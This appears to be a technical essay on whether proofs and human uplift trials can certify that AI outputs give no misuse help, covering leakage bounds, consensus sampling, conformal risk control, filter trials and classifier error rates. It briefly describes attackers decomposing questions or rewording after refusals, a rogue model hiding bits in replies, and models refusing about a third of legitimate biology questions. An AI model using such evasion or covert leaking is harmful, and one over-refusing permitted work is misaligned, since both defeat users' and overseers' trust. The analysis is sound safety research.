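The guide causes other problems because it doesn't take the prompt as input. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. It may also give that answer to a user who asks how often to shower. The guide also often can't distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a medical chatbot on topic but can't make its advice correct.

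### A limit on leaked information

Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging outputs one at a time misses the danger of combining them, and they define a limit on what someone can learn from a whole series of answers. They imagine an attacker with a question whose correct answer nobody should give them. Let p₀ be the attacker's belief in the correct answer before using the model, as a probability, and p₁ their belief afterwards. The leakage is

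p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm measures how many times the attacker's confidence has doubled. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p₁ because a ninefold rise from 10% to 90% seems much more dangerous than one from 0.1% to 0.9%:

| Belief before | Belief after | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 2.85 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 bits |

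In the third row, which is not in their paper, an attacker whose chance of being right rises from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as having learned almost nothing. This is a drawback, because a thousandfold increase could matter a great deal for a catastrophic weapon.

A defence satisfies a condition called information censorship if the expected leakage over a given number of questions is at most ε for every choice of questions and every attacker in a stated class. Attackers differ in what they already believe, so whoever defines the class has to decide what they might already know, just as in a specification of uplift for a class of users.

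Glukhov and colleagues prove that a defence with a limit of ε bits per question has a limit of nε bits over n questions, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. This term is zero if, for example, the question and the truth fully determine the model's answers. The defence needs no record of earlier questions, which is useful because an attacker can always start a new conversation. Repetition weakens this guarantee and near access-freeness in a similar way, because adding bits in the first corresponds to multiplying probabilities in the second.

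The condition can be met with a method adapted from the coin-toss survey. The user receives the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. A blank leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is t times the answer's leakage. Setting t to ε divided by the worst possible leakage keeps the expected leakage within the limit.

If a blank is useless to an honest user, the defence reduces the system's usefulness to a fraction t of what it was. If the worst answer leaks 2 bits and ε is 0.1 bits, users get a reply 5% of the time. Keeping the total leak within 0.1 bits over twenty questions lowers the limit per question to 0.005 bits, and users then get a reply one time in 400.

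Even then, the limit applies to an average over the coin tosses, not to each output. With t at 5%, the defence would satisfy its proved limit even though one attacker in twenty receives the dangerous answer in full on the first attempt. If each attacker asks twenty times, 64% receive it at least once.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every defence of this kind involves a trade-off. Honest users can learn a lot only if they want to know different things from attackers, or if the answers push attackers toward harmless conclusions. If a network administrator and an intruder both need to know whether a system has a certain flaw, a defence that withholds the answer from the intruder will also withhold it from the administrator.

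In their experiments, an automated attacker that pieced together answers to harmless-looking questions extracted more forbidden information than a standard attack on the model's safeguards did. The experiments measured leakage on multiple-choice questions and did not test the proposed defence. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless outputs can carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. The paper suggests that proved limits on information may be necessary.

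### What takes the place of the baseline

The three guarantees replace the comparison group of an uplift trial with something easier to calculate:

| Guarantee | What replaces the baseline | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | A model that never saw the protected work | How many times more probable any output becomes |
| Domain certification | A small guide model that never sees the prompt | The probability of each particular output |
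| Leakage bound | The attacker's belief before asking | The expected gain in that belief |

None of the proofs contains a term for a person's skill, laboratory work or whether an attack succeeds. However, the definition of near access-freeness implies a limit on people's success. After receiving an output, a user has some chance of succeeding at a task, which depends on their skill, equipment and luck. If we multiply both sides of the inequality in the definition by that chance and add up over all outputs, the user's chance of success with the model is at most 2^k times their chance with the safe model. This holds for novices and experts alike, and it doesn't require predicting what they will do.

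The result limits a ratio, so it doesn't give the user's probability of success. If someone would succeed one time in 10,000 with the safe model and k is 1, a single output raises that to at most two times in 10,000. Twenty outputs at one bit each would push the limit above 100%, where it no longer rules anything out. A researcher would have to study people to learn the success rate with the safe model.

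The guarantee also depends on the choice of safe model. Copyright protects a cookbook's wording but not its cooking methods. A model could therefore be near access-free for every document about a weapon and still explain how to make one, if the safe model for each document had learned the method from the others. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat the method itself as the protected work and remove every description of it from the safe model's training data. Even then, the safe model might derive the method from general science, and the limit would allow the real model to do the same.

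Domain certification is least suited to limiting misuse within the permitted subject. A chatbot for biologists needs a guide trained on biology, and that guide may assign a fairly high probability to dangerous biology. The method would work better for a company whose chatbot has no reason to discuss biology.

The leakage bound comes closest to specifying uplift for one user, because it starts from what the attacker already believes. But an attacker who is confident of the right answer may be unable to use it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, most people in the AI group who had a workable cloning plan still failed.

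### Newer certificates

Near access-freeness requires the developer to know which model is safe with respect to which work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) removes this requirement by combining several models, some of which are safe, without the developer needing to know which ones.

The algorithm picks a model at random and takes an output from it. It calculates the output's probability under each model, then accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all the values, where s is the number of models the developer believes are safe. Suppose there are five models, s is 3, and only one model would ever write a particular piece of malicious code. The three smallest values for that code are all zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. After R rejections, the algorithm declines to answer.

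Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", the combined system's chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. For example, if s is 3, R is 4, and the three safest models write something unsafe once in a million replies on average, the combined system does so at most four times in a million.

The drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer, and this happens more often when the models overlap less. With four rounds, the system declines about 6% of requests if each round accepts an output half the time, and 96% if each round accepts one only 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they tested the method only on artificial data and image generation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that identifies and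 excludes models that are unsafe for particular tasks. It also adds a guarantee of liveness, a term from distributed computing for a system's ability to keep responding.

Consensus sampling is better suited to catching one rogue model than to preventing misuse. If all the models know the same dangerous facts and the same attack defeats all their safeguards, they will agree on a harmful answer and the algorithm will release it. Kalai and colleagues make this point about attacks that work across many models, and also note that their bounds apply to each prompt separately. A rogue model could hide up to log₂(R + 1) bits in a reply, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4, so nine replies might be enough to leak a six-digit code.

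Other recent work certifies existing models without changing how they generate text. The results apply to a given prompt or to prompts drawn from a specified collection, and they often prove that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability of a bad output for individual prompts, then samples 300 adversarial prompts per task to estimate how common risky ones are. For a secure-coding task, it certified with 95% confidence that at least 27% of such prompts were risky for each model tested, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

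The certified ranges can also be very wide. *Lumos* (2025) reports limits on the probability of a safe answer when prompts contain sampled attacks. For one small Llama model, the average lower limit was 39% and the average upper limit was 90%. On one prompt, the range ran from 4% to 95%, which gives almost no information about whether the model is safe.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the possible continuations of a single prompt for those most likely to be harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful outputs found can prove that the chance of harm is at least a certain amount, even when that chance is extremely small. Proving that the chance is at most a certain amount is much harder, because unexamined continuations may also be harmful. Nazeri and colleagues also use a standard statistical interval based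 on random samples, but this requires many samples when harm is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion replies to a single prompt, all of them harmless.

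## Whether trial results can certify a guarantee about every output

None of the proofs about outputs covers the claim "no output of this model helps anyone do X". Trials measure help directly, but even a good trial result cannot establish this claim. Doing so would require four inferences, each of which fails for a different reason: from the average to each person, from the outputs that participants saw to all possible outputs, from volunteers to adversaries, and from a guarantee that holds on average to one that holds in each case.

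### From the average to each person

As in the exam example, AI can help some people and hinder others without the average showing it. Let a be the share of people who succeed with or without AI, h the share who succeed only with it, and d the share who succeed only without it. The success rate with AI is p₁ = a + h, and the rate without it is p₀ = a + d. A trial estimates p₁ and p₀, but these two rates aren't enough to determine a, h and d.

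They do limit h. Subtracting one equation from the other gives h = p₁ − p₀ + d, so h is at least p₁ − p₀. It can't be more than p₁, because everyone whom AI helps succeeds with it, or more than 1 − p₀, because those same people fail without it. Therefore

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Statisticians call these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the corresponding bounds for the share of people harmed by a treatment, and notes that randomization can't narrow them because it doesn't show how a person's results with and without the treatment are related. A larger sample doesn't narrow them either. *What's the Harm?* (2022) describes such bounds as the most anyone could learn from infinite data, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that populations with the same success rates can fall at either end of the range.

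The eight-week laboratory trial gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Success with AI | Success without AI | Share helped | Share hindered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5% to 44.7% | 0 to 31.2% |

The ranges ignore sampling error. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate with AI could be as high as 13%, and so could the share of people AI helped on the core tasks. Even if the measured rates are exact, all four people could have succeeded because of AI. In cell culture, the data are consistent with AI helping nearly 45% of people and hindering 31%.

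If AI never hinders anyone, d is zero and h is p₁ − p₀. But *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) points out that identifying the share who benefit always requires strong, untestable assumptions, even in a randomized trial. The assumption that AI never hinders anyone looks doubtful for the laboratory trial, where the models often recommended DNA fragments that could not have worked.

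Information collected about people before the trial can narrow the range for the share of people AI helps. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, so it helps between 20% and 50% of people. Suppose also that a skills test divides people into two halves, and the rate rises from 90% to 95% in the stronger half and from 10% to 45% in the weaker half. AI then helps 5% to 10% of the stronger half and 35% to 45% of the weaker half, or 20% to 27.5% overall. This works only if researchers can predict who would succeed without AI. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that a test of nonverbal reasoning was the only baseline measure that predicted success at cell culture in the internet group.

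The bounds also show that a trial can refute the guarantee more easily than support it. If p₁ is truly higher than p₀, access to the model must have helped somebody. To show that access helped nobody, a trial would have to establish that the upper bound on h is zero, which is true only if nobody succeeds with AI or everybody succeeds without it.

### From the outputs seen to every output

If an event has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, whether the event is a trial participant succeeding with AI or a reviewer finding a harmful reply. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no events occur, 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it routinely. The plan for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*,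 a study of a painkiller, called for 1,250 patients, so that if none had liver problems, the researchers could put the true rate below 2.4 in 1,000.

By the rule of three, showing that an event's rate is below one in a million requires about three million independent cases without the event. In the laboratory trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and participants attended an average of 37 sessions, so the AI group sent roughly 65,000 prompts. If reviewers had read every reply and found nothing harmful, the rule would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the rate of harmful replies. That bound is too low because replies to one person about the same failed experiment are not independent. Counting people instead of replies gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of people who would receive a harmful reply.

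A computer can generate three million replies without any participants, but somebody still has to judge them. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers miss half of all harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies doubles. If they never recognize some kind of help, such as a hint that matters only to a specialist, no number of replies is enough to bound how often it occurs.

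Engineers faced the same problem with computers that control aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

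Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers can conclude from a test without any failures. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, they derived the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance that it runs for another million is about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to replies. After a million harmless replies, there is a 50% chance that the next million will all be harmless. A popular chatbot writes far more than a million replies a day.

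Prior knowledge can add confidence, but it has to be strong to make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an engineer can test a system for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will last a million. The engineer needs almost all of that confidence before the test begins. A good record with earlier products also adds less than people might expect. If all n earlier products have turned out well, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, this leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. That figure assumes the eleventh resembles the others, but developers usually release a new model because it can do more than the old ones.

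Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can also produce a very low estimate. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and fail independently, both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli show that such an estimate can be far too low, using an example of programs that back each other up. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably still reveal none. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never confirm it for extremely reliable software. Independence is no easier to assume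 for a chatbot, because wording that gets past one safeguard may get past the next.

These limits depend partly on the testing budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only calculated how much testing each claim would require. Cheaper computing had since made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt became whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is correct. When the question is whether a reply helps, the oracle is the least reliable part of even a short test.

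### From volunteers to adversaries

The rule of three holds only for new cases that resemble the ones in the sample. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test inputs must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use, and that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

Volunteers in a trial are a poor sample of attackers. Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and agreed not to study the tasks at home. An attacker could study every evening, pay for advice and keep trying for years. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case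 frontier risk". Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it makes the two groups similar to each other, not to the people a developer is worried about.

Suppose one prompt in a million gets a complete harmful answer. Someone who tries prompts at random will need a million attempts on average, but someone who has read about the right prompt online needs only one. If attackers send every kind of prompt at most w times as often as trial volunteers do, their rate of harmful replies can be at most w times the volunteers' rate. With w = 1,000, a bound of 1 in 22,000 for volunteers becomes 1 in 22 for attackers. If attackers send prompts that volunteers would never send, no finite w exists, so the trial can't bound the attackers' rate.

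Attackers can also learn from a refusal and reword the request, so their attempts aren't independent. One person who finds a method can publish it and raise everyone's chances. The laboratory trial blocked messaging between participants to keep each person's result independent. This made the comparison cleaner but removed one way a real attack would spread.

A developer can recruit people who behave more like attackers, such as professional red-teamers working for large prizes. Failures by these recruits are more reassuring than failures by students, but the recruits still aren't a random sample of attackers, because nobody has a list of attackers to sample from. The confidence level attached to a 3/n bound therefore has no clear meaning for them.

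### From a guarantee on average to one for each case

Some statistical methods give a guarantee about the next case without assuming anything about how prompts are distributed or how good the model is. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, uses past cases to construct a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from ranges to any bounded loss that falls as a system becomes more cautious.

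Suppose a chatbot gives each draft answer a risk score and withholds the answer if the score is above a cutoff. For each of n test prompts, the loss is 1 if the chatbot would release a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The developer wants the expected loss on the next prompt to be at most α. Conformal risk control picks the least strict cutoff for which

(number of harmful answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

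With 999 test prompts and α = 1%, this is the least strict cutoff that lets through at most nine harmful answers. The extra 1 in the formula is the largest possible loss on the new prompt. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the test prompts, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is the average over all of them. The formula keeps that average at or below 1%. The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, but the chatbot will then have to withhold many answers.

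Very small values of α still require many test prompts. For α to be one in a million, the formula requires 999,999 test prompts without a single harmful answer, and with fewer prompts the method withholds everything. The rule of three requires about three times as many prompts because its guarantee is stronger. It is designed to hold for 95% of the sets of test prompts that a developer might have drawn, whereas this method's guarantee holds on average over all those sets.

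Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an average guarantee on software that outlines gut polyps. They used 1,000 medical images to calibrate the software to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the method met its target. But if the results followed a bell curve, nearly half of the splits had an average miss above 10%. Under this guarantee, the software could also miss an entire polyp in one image if it did well enough on the others.

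The method also suits outputs much better than people, because it requires the loss for each test case at every possible cutoff. A computer can recalculate this for a saved prompt, but a person in an uplift trial attempts the task under only one cutoff. Their results under the others are missing, just as S(0) is missing for someone who had the AI.

The loss must also never rise as the cutoff gets stricter. Without this condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Uplift doesn't always meet the condition. For example, if a chatbot names random digits of a lock's code, a filter that removes false statements makes the system stricter but also more helpful to users. Two 2026 papers extend the approach, though both still control an average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* relaxes the condition by showing that a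 form of stability is enough. *Conformal Policy Control* applies the approach to how an AI system chooses its actions, where a more cautious setting need not lower the expected loss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues further extend the guarantee to adversaries by scoring each test case by its worst result over a stated class of alterations. A developer could try every prompt in 50 rewordings and record a loss if any of them gets a harmful answer. The guarantee would then cover attackers who use those 50 rewordings, averaged over the requests they make. For arbitrary changes in the prompts, the published bound weakens quickly because it adds up a measure of the difference between each test case and the new one. With 1,000 test cases, a difference of 0.1% each makes the bound useless.

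*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether distribution-free methods can guarantee more than average accuracy. In its example, a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients. A patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, which holds for people with exactly their age, symptoms and history.

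Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee its reliability for every individual case unless its predictions are too vague to be useful. When characteristics vary continuously, a new patient differs at least slightly from every earlier one, and the data can't rule out an abrupt change in outcome for patients exactly like the new one. A predicted range for blood pressure would have to be infinitely wide on average. For a question with two answers, such as whether a reply is harmful, a method with 95% reliability for every prompt would have to include both answers in its prediction at least 90% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome among people with given characteristics, which is closer to what an uplift trial estimates.

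Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95% reliability within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple but demanding way to achieve it is to be 99.5% reliable overall. Even if the 0.5% of predictions that fail all fall on one group that makes up 10% of patients, at most 5% of that group's predictions fail. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Protecting every group as small as one prompt in a million at the same level would mean an overall error rate of 1 in 20 million, and conformal risk control would need about 20 million test prompts to reach it.

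The result still allows guarantees within groups defined in advance, such as men under 25. A developer could calibrate a chatbot separately for each language or subject, if each one has enough test prompts. This would prevent good results in English from hiding bad ones in Welsh, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from searching within a group for the few prompts that fail.

Strictly, the theorem about continuous characteristics doesn't apply to prompts, because there are only finitely many of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats separately the case where a characteristic takes only a few values. But almost every long prompt a user writes is untested, so in practice prompts are much closer to the continuous case.

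Data alone can't certify every output, but it could support conclusions about untested prompts if we could assume that similar prompts always get similarly safe answers. Mechanical engineers rely on this kind of continuity when they test a bridge with a heavier load than it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software generally lacks it, because failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events. The assumption looks no more reliable for language models, since a small change of wording can turn a chatbot's refusal into an answer.

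None of this rules out a proof that covers every prompt, if the proof is based on how the system works. Domain certification derives its bound from the rule the system uses to accept an answer, so the bound would hold even if nobody had tested the system.

### Tests that show an effect is small

A defender of trials can reply that nobody needs a guarantee about every output. A government needs to know whether access to a model makes many more people able to do harm, and a trial can test that directly if its designers choose the right hypothesis.

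Researchers usually assume that AI makes no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. In a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, they instead assume that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. For misuse, they might assume that AI at least doubles the success rate. They can reject that assumption and claim a smaller effect only if, in practice, the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. An equivalence test adds a lower margin to rule out a large drop as well.

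The choice of test affects who bears the risk of a weak trial. Butler and Finelli call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. When a developer treats "no significant difference" as reassurance, a smaller trial means a higher risk for the public. In a non-inferiority test, the significance level limits the public's risk whatever the sample size, and a trial that is too small usually fails to clear the model.

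The laboratory trial was a superiority trial, designed to detect a benefit from AI, but its results also show how a non-inferiority test would have turned out. The 95% interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't exclude a doubling and would have passed only with a margin above 2.62. With the 90% interval that equivalence tests usually use, it would still narrowly fail at a margin of 2.

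Hong and colleagues write that their results exclude effects over 2.6-fold, but that refers to their pooled analysis of all five tasks, whose interval happens to have the same upper end.

The verdict also depends on the scale. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates has an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, so the same trial would pass with a margin of 10 points. That margin is easy to meet when hardly anyone finishes the tasks. Researchers therefore have to justify both the margin and the scale before they see any data.

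For an 80% chance of passing at the 95% level, if AI in fact makes no difference, a trial would need roughly these numbers:

| Success rate without AI | Increase to rule out | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | Twofold | 460 |
| 6.6% | 1.2-fold | 6,700 |
| 0.1% | Twofold | 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2-fold | 470,000 |

The first of these trials would cost about $11 million and the second more than $160 million, based on the 2025 trial's cost of $1.9 million for 153 people. If AI multiplies success by 1.4, as the pooled analysis suggested, ruling out a doubling would take about 1,500 people in each group. Planners can easily underestimate how many participants they need. The methoxyflurane study had a stated power of 80% to rule out a risk ratio of 1.05, but its assumptions imply only about 6 liver problems among its 1,250 patients and 50 among 10,000 others. With so few events, the chance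 of ruling out that ratio would be under 10% if the two true rates were equal.

A large enough trial could certify, for example, that eight weeks of access to a particular version of a model at most doubles the rate at which people like the participants complete a task. It could also put an upper bound on the share of people the model helps, even without a comparison group, because this share can't exceed the success rate with AI. If none of 3,000 people with the model succeeded, the trial would show with 95% confidence that the model enables at most 0.1% of such people to succeed. But the same result would still be consistent with up to about 100 successes if 100,000 similar people tried.

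Neither claim limits what the model writes. All 3,000 people might have received complete and correct instructions but lacked the skill to follow them. A trained biologist might have succeeded with any one of those replies.

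## Using trials to test output filters and support safety cases

Suppose a filter releases an answer only when φ holds. Anyone who relies on the filter is assuming that outputs meeting φ give no uplift. A trial can disprove that assumption, though it can't prove that every output is harmless. If people with the filtered model succeed more often than people with only the internet, and chance can't explain the gap, then access helped some of them even though every answer they received met φ. This result counts against the filter only if the answers caused the gain, rather than the expectation of help, so a careful trial might give another group a chatbot that has no useful information about the task.

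The computer study by Zhang and colleagues comes close to such a test. Its participants used models with safeguards in place, and access still raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so the answers that got through gave uplift on these tasks. The safeguards may still have worked as intended, since many of the questions also come up in ordinary research and the developers may not have meant to block them.

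### A trial with three arms

If people with a filtered model do no better than people with only the internet, the filter may have removed the model's help, or the model may have had no help to give. A third group, with the same model and no filter, can separate these explanations. Let p_I, p_F and p_U be the success rates with the internet only, the filtered model and the unfiltered model. The uplift from the unfiltered model then splits into two parts:

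p_U − p_I = (p_F − p_I) + (p_U − p_F).

The first bracket is the uplift that remains with the filter on, and the second is the uplift that the filter removes. These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Internet only | Filtered | Unfiltered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | The filter removes the average uplift on this task |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | The filter removes 16 of the 20 points |
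| 10% | 30% | 30% | φ misses the help that matters |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The model gives no help on average, so the trial doesn't test the filter |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | People waste time on blocked requests |
| 10% | 35% | 30% | The filter mostly removes wrong answers |

The result in the fifth row might not hold outside the trial. Students in OpenAI's 2024 trial spent part of their five hours trying to get around refusals, but an attacker with months could give up on the model and search the internet instead.

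Showing that a model gives uplift can take far fewer participants than showing that a filter removes all of it. With the rates in the second row, a trial with about 60 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 30%. Detecting the remaining gap between 10% and 14% takes more than 1,000 people in each group.

Choosing a task is also difficult because researchers use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, as in the 2025 laboratory trial. A filter trained to block dangerous biology may not block questions about a harmless procedure. The researchers would have to retrain the filter to treat the stand-in as forbidden, and the trial would then test a slightly different filter from the one the public uses.

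At least one published trial, OpenAI's 2024 follow-up study, had all three arms. It randomly assigned people to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o. However, the comparison between the two models tested GPT-4o's training to refuse requests, not a separate output filter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes preliminary results from an internal uplift trial that is also relevant to the difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

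The computer and laboratory trials reported in February 2026 each include only part of the design. Zhang and colleagues had no group with unfiltered models, and Hong and colleagues had no group with the developers' safety classifiers switched on. Subtracting one trial's result from the other's would not isolate the effect of a filter, because the trials used different tasks and participants.

Developers more often compare safeguards by testing the model without human participants. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about the same with safeguards. These results show that the safeguards changed the model's performance, but not what a person would achieve with the answers the safeguards let through.

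### The output property as a surrogate

Developers can't count the attacks that a filter prevents. When they judge that number by the forbidden answers the filter lets through, which they can count, they use φ as a surrogate. Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure or tumor size instead of waiting to see who survives.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for such substitutes. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, his definition requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions:

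- the treatment improves the true outcome
- the treatment improves the surrogate
- the surrogate and the outcome are correlated
- the treatment's effect on the outcome becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate

For misuse, the "treatment" is access to the model, and the effect of interest is a rise in success. Let V be 1 if a person receives at least one answer that violates φ, and 0 otherwise. The fourth condition then means that people with the same V should succeed equally often, regardless of group.

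Suppose two-thirds of the unfiltered group receive a forbidden answer. If 40% of those people succeed, along with 10% of the others, the group's overall success rate is 30%. V is 0 for everyone using a model with a filter that enforces φ, and for everyone with only the internet. If 10% of each of these two groups succeed, violations of φ account for the unfiltered model's whole effect. If 14% succeed with the filtered model and 10% with only the internet, 4 points of uplift come from outputs that φ allows. Adjusting for V can't remove this gap, because V is the same for everyone in both groups.

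The comparison between the filtered and internet-only groups also has the advantage of random assignment. Within the unfiltered group, by contrast, people who obtain forbidden answers may be more skilled than those who don't, and that skill, rather than the answers, might explain their higher success rate.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes a later approach to surrogates that requires causal necessity, meaning that a treatment can change the outcome only if it also changes the surrogate. Applied to φ, this means that a model can help someone only by giving them a forbidden answer. Uplift in the filtered group would refute that claim.

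Few surrogates could pass a test this strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *SPIRIT-Surrogate* describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. A filter that removes 16 of 20 points of uplift would fail the test but still be worth having, as long as nobody assumes it removes all 20.

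The best-known warning about unproven surrogates comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, as on the placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate but also harmed the heart in a way the surrogate didn't measure.

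A filter could fail in a similar way if it reduces the number of flagged answers while the model gives equally useful help in a form the filter doesn't recognize. Evidence for a surrogate also may not carry over to a new treatment. The multiple sclerosis study tested whether relapses in the first year could stand in for later disability in patients taking natalizumab, although a similar study had already examined patients taking interferon. Likewise, a filter validated with one model would need new evidence when the developer releases a more capable one.

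### Output classifiers and their error rates

Anthropic's deployed filters are classifiers, AI models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden categories. In 2025, Anthropic wrote rules describing prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that might be legitimate but relate to the same threats. It generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them. These classifiers check the prompts and outputs of Claude Opus 4 in real time and block a narrow range of information, which at first concerned only biological weapons.

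"The classifier accepts this output" is an output property, and every released output meets it if the surrounding software works correctly. This guarantee covers every released output but provides little assurance of safety, because nobody has proved that accepted outputs are harmless. Anthropic wrote that "no classifier is perfect" and that some false positives, or wrongly blocked legitimate content, are inevitable.

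The false positive rate depends heavily on the subject and difficulty of the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of an early research version on two sets of chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder scientific questions. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness.

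More recently, Mahato (2026) found in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. These figures count every refusal on the provider's side, whether from the model or a filter, so they aren't directly comparable with the classifier results. A refusal rate of zero on legitimate questions also doesn't show how a model treats dangerous ones.

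Mahato then tested whether additional filters could distinguish dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. Two of the six combinations of model and filter met the study's initial standard, and both used Claude Opus. Opus alone intervened 55.3 percentage points more often on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones. Adding one filter reduced this difference by 4.3 points, and adding the other did not change it. Someone who looked only at the final refusals would have credited the filters with a distinction the provider had already made. A three-arm trial could lead to the same mistake if its "filtered" arm combined several safeguards.

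Counting refusals doesn't show what information remains in the answers people receive. Mahato also tried to measure this with automated graders, but after 7,200 judgments, none of the graders met the preset standards. The study therefore makes no claim about dangerous content removed or biological risk reduced. Despite its title, it uses "uplift" to mean changes in benchmark results and had no human participants.

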